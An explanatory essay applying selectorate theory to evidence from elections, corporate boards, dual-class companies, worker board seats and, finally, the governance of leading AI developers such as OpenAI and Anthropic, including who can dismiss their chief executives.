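In 1998, Brazil didn't have enough electronic voting machines for the whole country, so only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters used them. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, compared municipalities slightly above and slightly below this cutoff, which should be much alike apart from their voting method. The machines reduced blank and spoiled votes by more than a tenth of turnout, and the reduction was larger where more people were illiterate. They did not change turnout, and left-wing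 parties gained votes.

Fujiwara used a different comparison for health spending, because state politicians control much of it and answer to the whole state. Every state voted on paper in 1994 and by machine in 2002, but in 1998 the share of voters who used machines ranged from 15 percent in one state to 100 percent in others. Fujiwara looked for changes in spending whose timing matched each state's switch to machines.

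For example, suppose a full switch to voting machines raises health care's share of a state's budget by 3.4 percentage points. In a state where 80 percent of voters got machines in 1998, the share should rise by about 2.7 points after that election and another 0.7 after 2002. In a state where only 30 percent got them in 1998, it should rise by 1.0 and then 2.4. The first state should pull ahead after 1998, and the second should catch up after 2002. An unrelated trend, such as faster growth in urban states, would have to reverse at exactly the right election to produce the same pattern.

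Fujiwara found this pattern and estimated the full effect at 3.4 percentage points. Health care averaged about 10 percent of state budgets, so its share rose by roughly a third. Among mothers who had not finished primary school, the proportion with at least seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, and the proportion of babies with low birth weight fell by half a point from 7.7 percent. He found no such effects for more educated mothers. The result for prenatal visits is statistically weaker than those for health spending and birth weight, because a test that allows for there being only 27 states does not rule out chance.

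More votes counted and governments did more for public health, which seems to fit selectorate theory. The machines also changed who was in the coalition. If 100 people turn out and the number of valid votes rises from 78 to 88, a governor who needs more than half of them has to win 45 voters instead of 40, so W grows by only an eighth. However, most of the added voters are poor people who rely on public clinics, while many richer Brazilians pay for private care.

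In the version of the simple model that allows for different preferences, provision of a good depends on the total value that coalition members place on it. If the original 40 voters value public clinics at 0.5 each, the total is 20. Adding five voters who value them at 2 each enlarges the coalition by an eighth but raises the total by half, to 30.

Total spending also fits a change in the coalition's composition better than a change in its size. A leader with a larger coalition should spend more overall and keep less for herself. Fujiwara estimates that total state spending rose by about 13 percent, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no change. The evidence is clearer that governments shifted money towards what the new voters wanted.

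The clinics were also partly club goods. State legislators in Brazil often use budget amendments to send health teams to districts that support them. In 2002 the 94 members of São Paulo's legislature proposed 107 amendments that named the country's family health programme.

*Free or fair elections?*, another study of the introduction of the machines, found that they stopped officials from adding votes during the count but made it relatively more attractive to have people vote more than once. Politicians may therefore have changed their behaviour partly because more poor people's votes counted and partly because one kind of cheating had become harder.

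### Votes for women and seats for women

American states gave women the vote at different times before the Nineteenth Amendment extended it nationally in 1920. In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008), the economist Grant Miller compared each state before and after its suffrage law and found that child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent and local spending on public health rose by about a third. The decline was in deaths from infectious diseases that better hygiene could prevent.

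Suffrage roughly doubled the number of voters, a much larger change in W than the Brazilian machines produced. It also roughly doubled S, so W/S stayed about the same and supporters' loyalty should not have changed. This makes the case a good test of size, except that the new voters were all women, and politicians believed that women cared especially about children's health. Crediting the result to size alone assumes that adding the same number of men would have saved as many children.

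States also chose when to extend the vote. A state where reformers were gaining influence might have passed a suffrage law and cleaned up its milk supply at about the same time. Miller reduces this problem by comparing changes around the date of each law, but the dates were not random.

Since the mid-1990s, Indian states have reserved a third of village council head posts for women, choosing the villages at random. In *Women as Policy Makers* (2004), the economists Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo studied 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan. Those whose head had to be a woman invested more than the others in what local women had asked for, particularly drinking water.

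The reservation left the number of voters unchanged, so coalition size cannot explain the difference. Because the villages were chosen at random, the result is much more reliable than a comparison of countries, and it is good evidence that who holds power affects which public goods people get.

But the law changed the leader, not her supporters. The same villagers voted in both kinds of council, and if they had dictated policy, the head's sex would have made no difference. This is consistent with selectorate theory, in which a leader can spend whatever she doesn't need to stay in power on her own causes. A female head who pays for wells may be doing that. Applying the finding to coalitions requires assuming that essential supporters press for their own preferences as effectively as a council head acts on hers.

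### How strong is the evidence?

There is fairly strong evidence that coalition size is correlated with the provision of public goods, but weak evidence that it is a cause. Countries whose institutions suggest a large coalition tend to provide more public goods, and this holds for many outcomes in the theorists' later tests. Much of that evidence comes from the theorists, using indices they designed, and none of it separates the effect of the number of essential supporters from the effects of the institutions used as a proxy for it. The Brazilian and American studies support the narrower claim that counting more people's votes can change policy, but in both cases the new voters differed from the old ones.

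Those studies also all took place in elections with thousands or millions of voters, whereas selectorate theory makes its most distinctive predictions about leaders who need the support of a few dozen people at most. The evidence on how a coalition of 20 differs from one of 200 still comes from comparing countries, where the available measures are at their worst.

The evidence that a coalition's composition matters is better, at least for which goods a government chooses. The Indian study has the strongest design of those discussed here, and the changes in Brazil were in the services that the newly counted voters used. The comparison of the East Asian dictatorships also supports this, but with many more uncontrolled differences. None of this shows that composition matters more than size for how much a leader spends in total.

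Democracies are on average healthier and better educated than autocracies, but researchers disagree about how much of this difference democracy causes. Fujiwara cites some studies that found higher government spending after democratisation and others that found no difference between the policies of democracies and autocracies. He also quotes a survey by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, which described the evidence on redistribution as "both voluminous and full of contradictory results".

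Part of the trouble may be that countries called democracies differ in important ways. Fujiwara mentions a study of Chile by Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson, who found that voting without secrecy had helped sustain patron-client relationships. Landlords who could see how their workers voted could tell them how to vote, so the size of Chile's formal electorate was a poor guide to how many people a politician had to please. A data set that recorded only whether the country held competitive elections would have missed this.

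## Does coalition size work the same way inside firms?

The founders of selectorate theory have applied it to companies. In Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita told a Harvard audience that the theory covers all organisations and that he and his colleagues had also studied corporations. *Holding On To Power* (2024), an extract from Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's popular book *The Dictator's Handbook*, applies the theory to large listed companies. The selectorate is the shareholders, often millions of them, but the winning coalition is often no more than 10 to 15 people, typically the directors and a few senior managers.

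This coalition is smaller than one counted in shareholders' votes. Both directors and shareholders can remove a chief executive, but directors can do it at any meeting, while shareholders have to replace the directors first. Large shareholders matter in both coalitions because they can swing a shareholder vote and often have a representative on the board.

A chief executive usually needs the support of only a few people and could draw them from a much larger pool. The Handbook therefore puts most listed companies in the same category as autocracies with rigged elections.

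### What counts as a public good in a company?

Salaries, perks and stock options are a company's private goods. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call dividends and rises in the share price its public goods, because every share benefits equally, including those whose owners want the chief executive gone. But the company's customers and people who live near its factories get nothing from a dividend, so these rewards are closer to club goods. A dividend doesn't quite fit that category either, because it is money divided among the shares. A cheaper manufacturing process is a better example of a club good, because it makes every share worth more at once.

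The theory therefore predicts that a larger coalition in a state will bring more clean water for everybody, while a larger coalition in a company will bring better returns for the owners. The company's customers will benefit only if whatever raises those returns is also good for them.

The number of people in the coalition also matters less than how much of the company they own. Suppose that the coalition holds a fraction s of the shares, and that a dollar spent on the business adds r dollars to the company's value. If the chief executive gives her coalition that dollar as extra pay, they get all of it. If she spends it on the business, their shares rise by sr. They prefer the second only if

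r > 1/s

Olson's autocrat follows the same rule when he takes a share s of national output. Directors who together own 2 percent of the company would rather pay themselves a dollar than invest it, unless the investment returned more than $50. If they own 20 percent, a return of more than $5 is enough. The law and public embarrassment limit how much directors can pay themselves, so the choice is rarely this stark. But a board of eleven could own either share, so we can't infer from its size what return it would require.

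### Hewlett-Packard

Carly Fiorina became chief executive of the computer maker Hewlett-Packard in 1999. She inherited a board of 14, including three relatives of the founders, and by 2001 it had shrunk to 10. That September she announced a merger with its rival Compaq. Walter Hewlett and David Woodley Packard, sons of the founders, campaigned against it. According to Heritage Institute's *HP*, 49 percent of shareholder votes were cast against the deal.

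Fiorina won, and the new board of 11 included five people from Compaq. In 2004 the directors' pay roughly doubled, to between $200,000 and $220,000, while the dividend stayed at 32 cents a share. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith interpret these changes as a leader replacing inherited supporters with people who owed her their seats, and perhaps paying them more to stay loyal. The board still forced her out in February 2005, when the shares stood at about $20, down from $53.43 the day before the company announced her appointment.

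Their explanation is that directors' pay could not satisfy people with a lot of stock. The arithmetic supports this, since a director with a million shares would lose as much from a ten-cent fall in the share price as she gained from a $100,000 raise.

The history fits the selectorate account less well. Packard had left the board by 2000 and Hewlett by 2002, so two of the founders' three relatives were gone well before the board removed Fiorina. INSEAD's *Board Leadership Successions at Hewlett-Packard* (2016) adds that the share price was rising and results were starting to appear when she was fired. Her successor, Mark Hurd, produced excellent results but lost the job after a personal scandal. The case illustrates well why ownership matters, but it is easy to tell a selectorate story about almost any firing after the fact.

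### Do larger coalitions produce more fraud?

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2004) test this more systematically in *The Political Economy of Corporate Fraud*. They hypothesize that a larger coalition should produce both better returns for shareholders and more false accounts. A chief executive with a large coalition has to spend more to keep it, so she has less in reserve when the company does badly. She is then more likely to lose her job over poor results, which gives her more reason to hide them.

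They compared 372 randomly chosen American listed companies with 91 that had faced allegations of securities fraud, using data from 1989 to 2001. Their main measures of W were the number of officers and directors, which averaged about 12.5, and the number of officers who received stock options. For S they used the number of shares and several measures of how concentrated ownership was.

Among companies with no fraud allegations, an increase of three people on both measures of W was associated with a fall in insiders' rewards from about 4 percent of all benefits to about 3 percent, and with about 10 percent higher growth in market value. Dividends barely changed.

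Company size may explain much of the first of these results, because "all benefits" includes the company's entire market value. A company worth $100 million that pays its insiders $4 million scores 3.8 percent, while one worth $10 billion that pays them $40 million scores 0.4 percent. Big companies also tend to have more officers. The regression adjusts for the number of shares, but that is only a rough guide to size. The theorists report that the effect of governance on performance weakens when they compare each company only with itself over time. They attribute this to having only 3.2 years of data per company on average. That explanation is reasonable, but it leaves the causal claim with little support.

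The fraud predictions look much stronger. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith fitted their model to the years before 1997 and applied it to 255 later company-years. An alleged fraud followed within two years for 11 of the 13 company-years with the highest predicted risk, but for only four of the 163 with the lowest.

That 85 percent hit rate would be lower in the real market, because the data include every known fraud but only a sample of other companies. If the sample contained one in twenty of the other companies, the two false alarms would represent forty, and the hit rate would be 11 out of 51, or about 22 percent, which would still be high enough for a useful warning.

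But a model can predict fraud well for reasons other than coalition size. This one has 16 variables, including pay, dividends and ownership. In the version fitted to all years, each additional officer was associated with about 9 percent higher odds of fraud, and each additional external director with about 9 percent lower odds. The theorists' interpretation is that external directors are usually outside the coalition, so more of them on a board of a given size means a smaller W. A simpler explanation is that outsiders are more willing to question the accounts.

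Each doubling in the number of shares was associated with about 60 percent higher odds of fraud, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. More shares should mean a larger selectorate, which makes the chief executive's job safer and gives her less need to lie. The higher odds may arise because large companies attract more investigators. The result for ownership concentration fits the theory better. The risk of fraud was greatest at intermediate levels, where large shareholders can threaten a chief executive who does not effectively own the company herself.

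Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also found that insiders' rewards were lower than expected around the time of a fraud, and concluded that executives mostly lie to protect their jobs rather than to enrich themselves. They may be right, but false accounts inflate a firm's market value, which would lower their measure of insiders' rewards even if nobody's pay changed.

### Customers have no vote, but they can leave

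A company's customers supply its revenue but have no part in choosing its leader unless they own shares. They resemble taxpayers without a vote, except that they can often switch quickly to a competitor. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), called this "exit" and contrasted it with "voice", which means staying and complaining.

Exit protects customers only if they can see the harm and have somewhere to go. Suppose that a product harms its n customers and that the company could prevent this at a cost of c. Let q be the chance that a customer notices the harm, e the chance that one who notices will leave, and m the profit the company makes on each customer. Leaving aside lawsuits and conscience, prevention pays if

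n × q × e × m > c

With a million customers and a profit of $20 on each, the company would earn $20 million, and preventing the harm would cost it $2 million. If half the customers would notice the harm and half of those would leave, the company would lose $5 million by doing nothing, so it will prevent the harm. If only 5 percent would notice and half of those would leave, it would lose $500,000 and will do nothing. It will also do nothing if everyone would notice but only 5 percent could leave, because it would lose $1 million.

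The size of the harm does not appear in the formula. A harm of $100 per customer, or $100 million altogether, affects the decision only by making customers more likely to notice or leave. Harm to bystanders does not affect the decision, since they have no business to withdraw.

A company that gets money from sources other than its customers can also ignore them for longer. Investors who will cover years of losses give a chief executive roughly the same freedom that oil revenue gives a ruler. But investors usually expect customers to pay eventually, and may demand voting rights in return for their money.

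### Competition, takeovers and the law

Competition limits how much a chief executive can waste on her coalition. A government that gives a tenth of its budget to cronies keeps its territory, but a company that raises prices to reward cronies may lose its market. Competition helps customers with anything they can compare, such as price, but it can make hidden harms worse, because a company that skips a precaution customers can't see can undercut one that pays for it.

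Takeovers remove the leader's advantage in making credible promises. A company that bids for another can pay cash for every share, so the shareholders don't need to trust it afterwards. Managers have responded with defences such as the poison pill, which lets other shareholders buy new shares at a discount if a bidder acquires too many. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite several studies in which such defences reduced the value of the company.

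However, the threat of dismissal is weaker than one might expect. The economist Michael Weisbach estimated that turnover among chief executives was only 6.1 percent even in the worst-performing tenth of companies.

The third difference from a state is that a company operates under laws it does not make. Saddam Hussein could purge his coalition without warning, but American securities rules forced Fiorina to disclose her plans while her opponents still had time to organise. *Hewlett-Packard Under Carly Fiorina, and After Her* describes how she also had to persuade regulators in the United States and Europe that the merger would not harm competition. Courts can also make a company compensate people who have no vote in it and no way to leave.

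But legal penalties have to make misconduct unprofitable for the people who decide on it. *Profitable Misconduct* (2026) argues that managers' pay contracts often undermine penalties, including those on the managers themselves. Suppose misconduct would earn a company $10 million, with an expected fine of $6 million for the company and $1 million for the manager. The shareholders can pay her an extra $2 million to go ahead, and both sides still gain. The paper also finds that reducing fines for companies that report themselves or set up compliance programmes can increase harm, because it makes misconduct more profitable.

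### Companies where a few people hold the votes

Dual-class companies issue some shares with more votes than others. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, she needs only a little over 9 percent of the shares for a majority of the votes. Nobody can then outvote her, so she has no coalition to satisfy in the ordinary sense. By the rule above, with s as her stake, she would gain from taking a dollar for herself unless it cost the company more than about eleven dollars.

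Share prices suggest that investors value control. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite studies showing that voting shares sell for more than otherwise similar non-voting shares. The premium is usually small in the United States, but the economist Luigi Zingales found a premium of 82 percent in Milan. Buyers presumably pay it because votes give access to benefits that other shareholders don't get, though the premium doesn't show what those benefits are.

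Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick studied the companies more directly in *Extreme Governance* (2010). On average, insiders in American dual-class companies held roughly 60 percent of the votes and 40 percent of the rights to dividends and other cash. Because the two shares differ, the economists could estimate their effects separately. Companies were worth more when insiders had a larger claim on the cash and less when insiders had more of the votes. The estimates were similar but less certain when the economists corrected for companies choosing their own share structure.

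*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), by Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie, found a similar pattern in how managers spent money. The more insiders' share of the votes exceeded their financial stake, the more chief executives earned and the more likely they were to make acquisitions that reduced shareholder value.

Both studies suggest that insiders who need fewer outside votes do less for other shareholders, and that a large financial stake partly offsets this. Neither study measures effects on customers. A founder whom nobody can remove can neglect customers, but can also spend money protecting them even if other shareholders object.

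### Giving workers seats on the board

A 1994 reform in Germany provides a test of whether adding a group to the board changes what a company pays for. German stock corporations have a supervisory board, which appoints, pays and can dismiss the managers. Until 1994, workers elected at least a third of the board's members in nearly every stock corporation. The reform kept this requirement for older corporations but abolished it for those founded on or after 10 August 1994, unless they had more than 500 employees.

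In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) compared corporations founded in the two years before that date with those founded in the two years after. The date came from a last-minute political compromise, and they found no sign that founders delayed incorporation to avoid the rule. They also used limited liability companies, whose rules did not change, to check for other differences between older and younger firms. Among small listed corporations, workers held 29 percent of board seats in the older group and about 3 percent in the younger one.

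Workers' seats on company boards made no detectable difference to wages. After adjusting for the kinds of workers each firm employed, Jäger and colleagues estimated effects between 0.4 and 2.3 percent, and their main comparisons ruled out effects above about 4 percent. Pay was no more equal, and workers' share of what the firm produced did not rise.

Investment did not fall either, and may have risen, although some economists had predicted that owners would invest less if workers could claim more of the proceeds. NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020), which summarizes an earlier version of the paper, reports long-term capital stocks 40 to 50 percent larger in firms with worker seats. That version also found less outsourcing. But Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, now say only that these firms had "if anything, slightly higher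 capital intensity", so the large figure deserves little weight.

Coalitions can still matter in firms. On a board of nine with three worker representatives, the six members chosen by shareholders can appoint or dismiss managers without the workers' votes. The workers have joined the selectorate, but managers need their support only if the shareholders' side splits. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half the board, but the shareholders' side still breaks ties. Selectorate theory would therefore predict little change from either arrangement.

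Jäger and Schoefer also point to workers' lack of formal power. They add that many European firms already consult staff informally, and that unions and labour laws may already deal with the problems board seats would address.

The closest test of giving workers real power comes from the German coal and steel industry, where a 1951 law gave them half the board seats. Jäger and colleagues cite a study by Jan Svejnar that found the law raised wages by 6 percent. The theory predicts this, but Svejnar compared average wages across whole industries, which is a much weaker design than comparing firms on either side of a cutoff date.

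Later studies of minority seats mostly match the German results. Jäger and Schoefer report similar findings for large French firms after a 2015 reform. With Shakked Noy, they examined ten major reforms using data from 14 European countries and found no significant effect on wage growth, workers' share of income or productivity growth, though the estimates were imprecise.

Finland is a partial exception. A 1991 law gave workers a right to representation in firms with at least 150 employees and let firms negotiate its form with their staff. Wages rose slightly and labour productivity rose more, even though workers gained little decision-making power. Jäger and Schoefer suggest that the arrangement worked by helping managers and workers share information. The basic selectorate model omits this effect because its supporters can only keep or abandon a leader, not give her new information.

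## Who can remove the head of an AI developer?

At five leading American AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, some person or body has the legal power to dismiss the chief executive. Only OpenAI's board has used that power since the present race to build large AI models began, and its decision was reversed after four days.

### Who holds the votes

Meta and xAI are the simplest cases. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, holds shares with extra votes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. These shares give him a majority of the votes, so nobody can remove him against his will. xAI, which develops the Grok models, now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, and The Straits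 Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the listing concentrated power with Musk.

Other shareholders can complain to a leader who controls most of the votes, but they cannot overrule him. For years, activists raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted them. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Meta presumably agreed because of pressure from people Zuckerberg could not outvote.

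Demis Hassabis runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, could replace him. Pichai answers to Alphabet's board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half of the votes that elect the board, but neither has a majority alone. Hassabis therefore needs Pichai's support, while Pichai needs the support of both founders, or of one founder and many other shareholders.

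OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a business under the nonprofit's control to attract investors. The nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive. They chose their own successors, and investors elected none of them.

Anthropic divides the power between its Long-Term Benefit Trust and its seven co-founders, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. The trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the board's directors. The co-founders hold one special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Ordinary shareholders have the other 49.9 percent.

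Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is one of the seven. The trust cannot dismiss him directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but the directors it elects can if they agree. The other founders cannot protect him by replacing those directors, because their special share doesn't count in those elections.

Any four of the seven founders can decide how the special share votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If the founders deadlock, it votes in the same proportions as everybody else's shares, which The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) calls an unusual choice. Seven founders can tie only if somebody abstains, but if one left, the other six could split evenly, and ordinary shareholders would then decide.

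### OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had six members, including Altman, and four of them made the decision without consulting investors. Altman returned four days later, after what *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes as an unprecedented employee revolt and huge pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

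Microsoft was the most important of those investors. It had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied the computing power OpenAI needed to train and run its models. Within three days of the dismissal, it had offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed it.

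The board needed only four votes to remove Altman, but installing a successor required wider support. In the repeated version of the selectorate model, a challenger has to assemble his own coalition. Here that meant engineers who would come to work, a supplier who would keep the computers running, and investors who would pay for both. The board named two interim chief executives in three days, and neither could assemble that coalition.

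The loyalty norm (W/S) helps explain why the staff found it so easy to rebel. People who desert one leader usually risk having no place under the next. Microsoft's offer covered everyone, so an OpenAI engineer's chance of a job with Altman was close to 1, and the board could promise nothing better. Staff also stood to lose money if the company collapsed, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many may also have trusted Altman more than directors who had barely explained their decision. We can't tell from this episode how much each motive mattered.

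Altman's return to OpenAI suggests that an AI developer's real coalition consists of the people whose departure would ruin the company, whatever its charter says. His return depended on Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, while most of the directors could be replaced.

This is a single, unusual case, though. OpenAI had fewer than 800 employees, a single main supplier of computing power and another company ready to hire everyone at once. Hewlett-Packard's board dismissed Carly Fiorina without a comparable revolt. An independent review later found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. Staff might have reacted differently if the directors had announced a serious safety failure and produced the evidence. The threat to leave is powerful only when staff can leave together, have somewhere to go, and will stay if they get the leader they want.

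The table applies this reasoning to all five developers as they stood in late 2026. The likely coalitions are estimates, because outsiders can rarely see whose support a leader needs until somebody withdraws it.

| Developer and leader | Formal selectorate | Likely coalition | Groups with no say |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Altman) | Directors of the OpenAI Foundation and the company directors they appoint | Most of those directors, leading technical staff, the largest investors and computing suppliers | Users, the general public |
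| Anthropic (Amodei) | Trustees, directors and co-founders, with ordinary shareholders voting on a minority of board seats | The trust's directors, at least four co-founders, leading technical staff, the largest computing suppliers | Users, the general public |
| Google (Pichai, with Hassabis at Google DeepMind) | Alphabet's directors and voting shareholders | Page and Brin for Pichai; Pichai for Hassabis | Users, the general public, holders of non-voting shares |
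| Meta (Zuckerberg) | Directors and shareholders, whom Zuckerberg can outvote | Zuckerberg himself | Users, the general public |
| xAI (Musk) | SpaceX's directors and shareholders, among whom Musk is dominant | Musk himself | Users, the general public |

Technical staff are in the coalitions at OpenAI and Anthropic but not at Google and Meta, because Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising. If their AI researchers walked out, both companies would be harmed but would survive. The same walkout might leave OpenAI or Anthropic with very little business to run.

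### Giving other interests a hold on the leader

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to make their leaders answer to more than investors. Both are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of other people the company affects. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

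This legal form changes what directors must consider but not who can remove them. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike the balance, and they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June 2026, when 2 percent would have cost about $19 billion. At its November listing price of $83 a share, about 24,100 shares are enough. The listing therefore made it much easier for shareholders to sue Anthropic's directors over its mission, but people who only use its chatbot, Claude, still can't.

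A director of an ordinary public benefit corporation may lawfully put safety ahead of profit, but the shareholders may then lawfully replace her. They can't replace the directors elected by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, because the trustees decide whether those directors keep their seats. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the arrangements shield the trustees from any financial interest in the company so that they can weigh the public's interests alongside the shareholders'. The number of directors the trustees elect rose in stages, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes, and had reached a majority by the time of the listing.

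OpenAI's equivalent is the OpenAI Foundation, the original nonprofit under a new name. In late 2024, OpenAI announced plans to restructure. In April 2025, a group of AI researchers, legal scholars and others, including three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block any change that took control away from the nonprofit. OpenAI gave up the part of its plan that would have done so, and completed the restructuring in October 2025. The foundation then had about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint and remove all of the company's directors.

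The attorneys general allowed the restructuring after OpenAI accepted several conditions. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation's safety and security committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, and the committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before major changes to its governance. These conditions give the two elected officials some influence over the company, but neither can dismiss Altman.

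The foundation is a weaker check because its directors are unlikely to discipline a company board made up largely of themselves. When the restructuring took effect, the two boards had almost the same members, including Altman.

Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, argues that arrangements like these are less effective than they appear. His main reason, which fits what happened in 2023, is that anyone who controls the money, computing power or technical knowledge a company needs can put pressure on its directors, whoever appoints them. Even directors who care only about the public may give in if the company would otherwise fail. Outside directors also tend to know less about the technology than the people they supervise, so they may miss a danger that a more selfish insider would recognise.

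Weiss also doubts that capping investors' profits, as OpenAI did until its 2025 restructuring, makes them more careful. Suppose that longer testing would cost investors 10 now and have a one-in-ten chance of making their shares worth 300 more later. Their expected gain is 20, so they should support it. If a cap lets them keep only 50 of the 300, they expect to lose 5 and should oppose it. And a large technology company that invests to get early access to new models, or to find a customer for its data centres, may not care much about the cap.

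He adds that directors of ordinary companies can already spend on safety if they can plausibly connect it to long-term value, and that unusual structures may put off investors and talented staff. Anthropic's fundraising is evidence against the claim about investors. It had raised about $141 billion by the end of June 2026, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that its listing brought in another $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised by going public. But investors might still reject an ordinary startup with a structure they accept from one of the most sought-after companies in the world.

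Observers also disagree about how much the trust could do against determined opposition. One early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, noted that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. A later reading of the company's charter, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, concluded that Anthropic could not disempower the trust as long as the trust kept its special shares. Both predate the listing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the 2026 filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them.

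If he is right, the trust can dismiss Amodei and make the dismissal last only if the founders or the employees refuse to join in overruling it. The trust would then have much less power than its majority on the board suggests, but it could still decide the outcome if the founders or the staff were divided. OpenAI's directors faced an almost unanimous staff, whereas Anthropic's employees might well divide over an accusation that their chief executive had been reckless about safety.

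### Shareholders, suppliers and governments in late 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The buyers joined the selectorate but not the coalition, because the founders can outvote them and the trust elects most of the board. According to The Legal 500, the first draft of the filing had no founders' share, and Anthropic added it in a later draft. Without the founders' share, the new shareholders would have had much more influence over the remaining board seats.

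In the basic model, a larger selectorate makes the leader safer. That effect is probably small here, because someone who buys a few shares cannot take the place of a co-founder or a leading researcher.

The listing may have changed the position of Anthropic's staff more. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), it is expected to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper. Once they can sell their shares, they can afford to leave, so a threat to resign is more believable. They will also have less reason than OpenAI's staff had in 2023 to rescue the company by bringing back a particular leader.

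The founders own about 10 percent of Anthropic, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). By the rule for company insiders in the previous section, people with that stake would gain from taking a dollar for themselves unless doing so cost the company more than ten dollars. The founders have pledged to give 80 percent of their shares to charity. If they cared only about the money they will keep, their effective stake would be 2 percent and the threshold would rise to fifty dollars, but people who make such a pledge presumably also care how much their charities receive.

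OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a stock listing in June 2026 and may go public as early as 2027. In July it gave board seats to David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the bank BNY, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* reports. Those appointments added members to the coalition but not a new kind of interest, and a listing would change little more as long as the foundation appoints the directors. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was an early donor, tried to oust Altman through the courts. The case failed in May because a jury found that he had sued too late, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork For IPO* (2026).

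Computing suppliers are more plausibly part of the coalition than most shareholders are. Anthropic has agreed to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion for cloud computing, whether or not it uses the capacity. Google, Microsoft and five chip companies also bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the listing. The shares Anthropic reserves mainly for its business partners carry no general voting rights, so the suppliers' influence comes from the computing power they provide.

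In 2023, OpenAI could not have replaced Microsoft within a week. Anthropic has several suppliers and could move some of its work from one to another, though not quickly or cheaply. Having several suppliers adds a few members to the coalition but makes each one easier to replace. They all profit when AI developers use more computing power, however, so another supplier would have much the same interests as the rest. The fixed payments also make it expensive for any chief executive to stop selling a product, since they would still be due.

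Governments have no vote on who runs these companies, but some can stop them from selling a model. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine a developer that refuses. In the United States, defence secretary Pete Hegseth sanctioned Anthropic in 2026 under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), an investor research page, says a federal court ruled in August that the government's designation of the company was unlawful retaliation. A developer's leader therefore needs officials' tolerance, but can go to court if they withdraw it. Mint reported in June that OpenAI and the Trump administration were discussing a government stake in the company, on undisclosed terms.

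Whether a government widens the coalition depends on whom it answers to. If ministers need the votes of people whom a product could harm, they have a reason to block it, and the developer's chief executive has to consider millions of people he could otherwise ignore. If an official acts for himself or a few allies, the chief executive has only one more person to please.

### Users

Users are in none of these selectorates. In *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, Popular AI (2026) tells Claude's users that the same few people would still make the important decisions even if users paid for a subscription or bought shares. A user who buys an ordinary Anthropic share gets a vote, but only as a shareholder, and the founders can outvote her.

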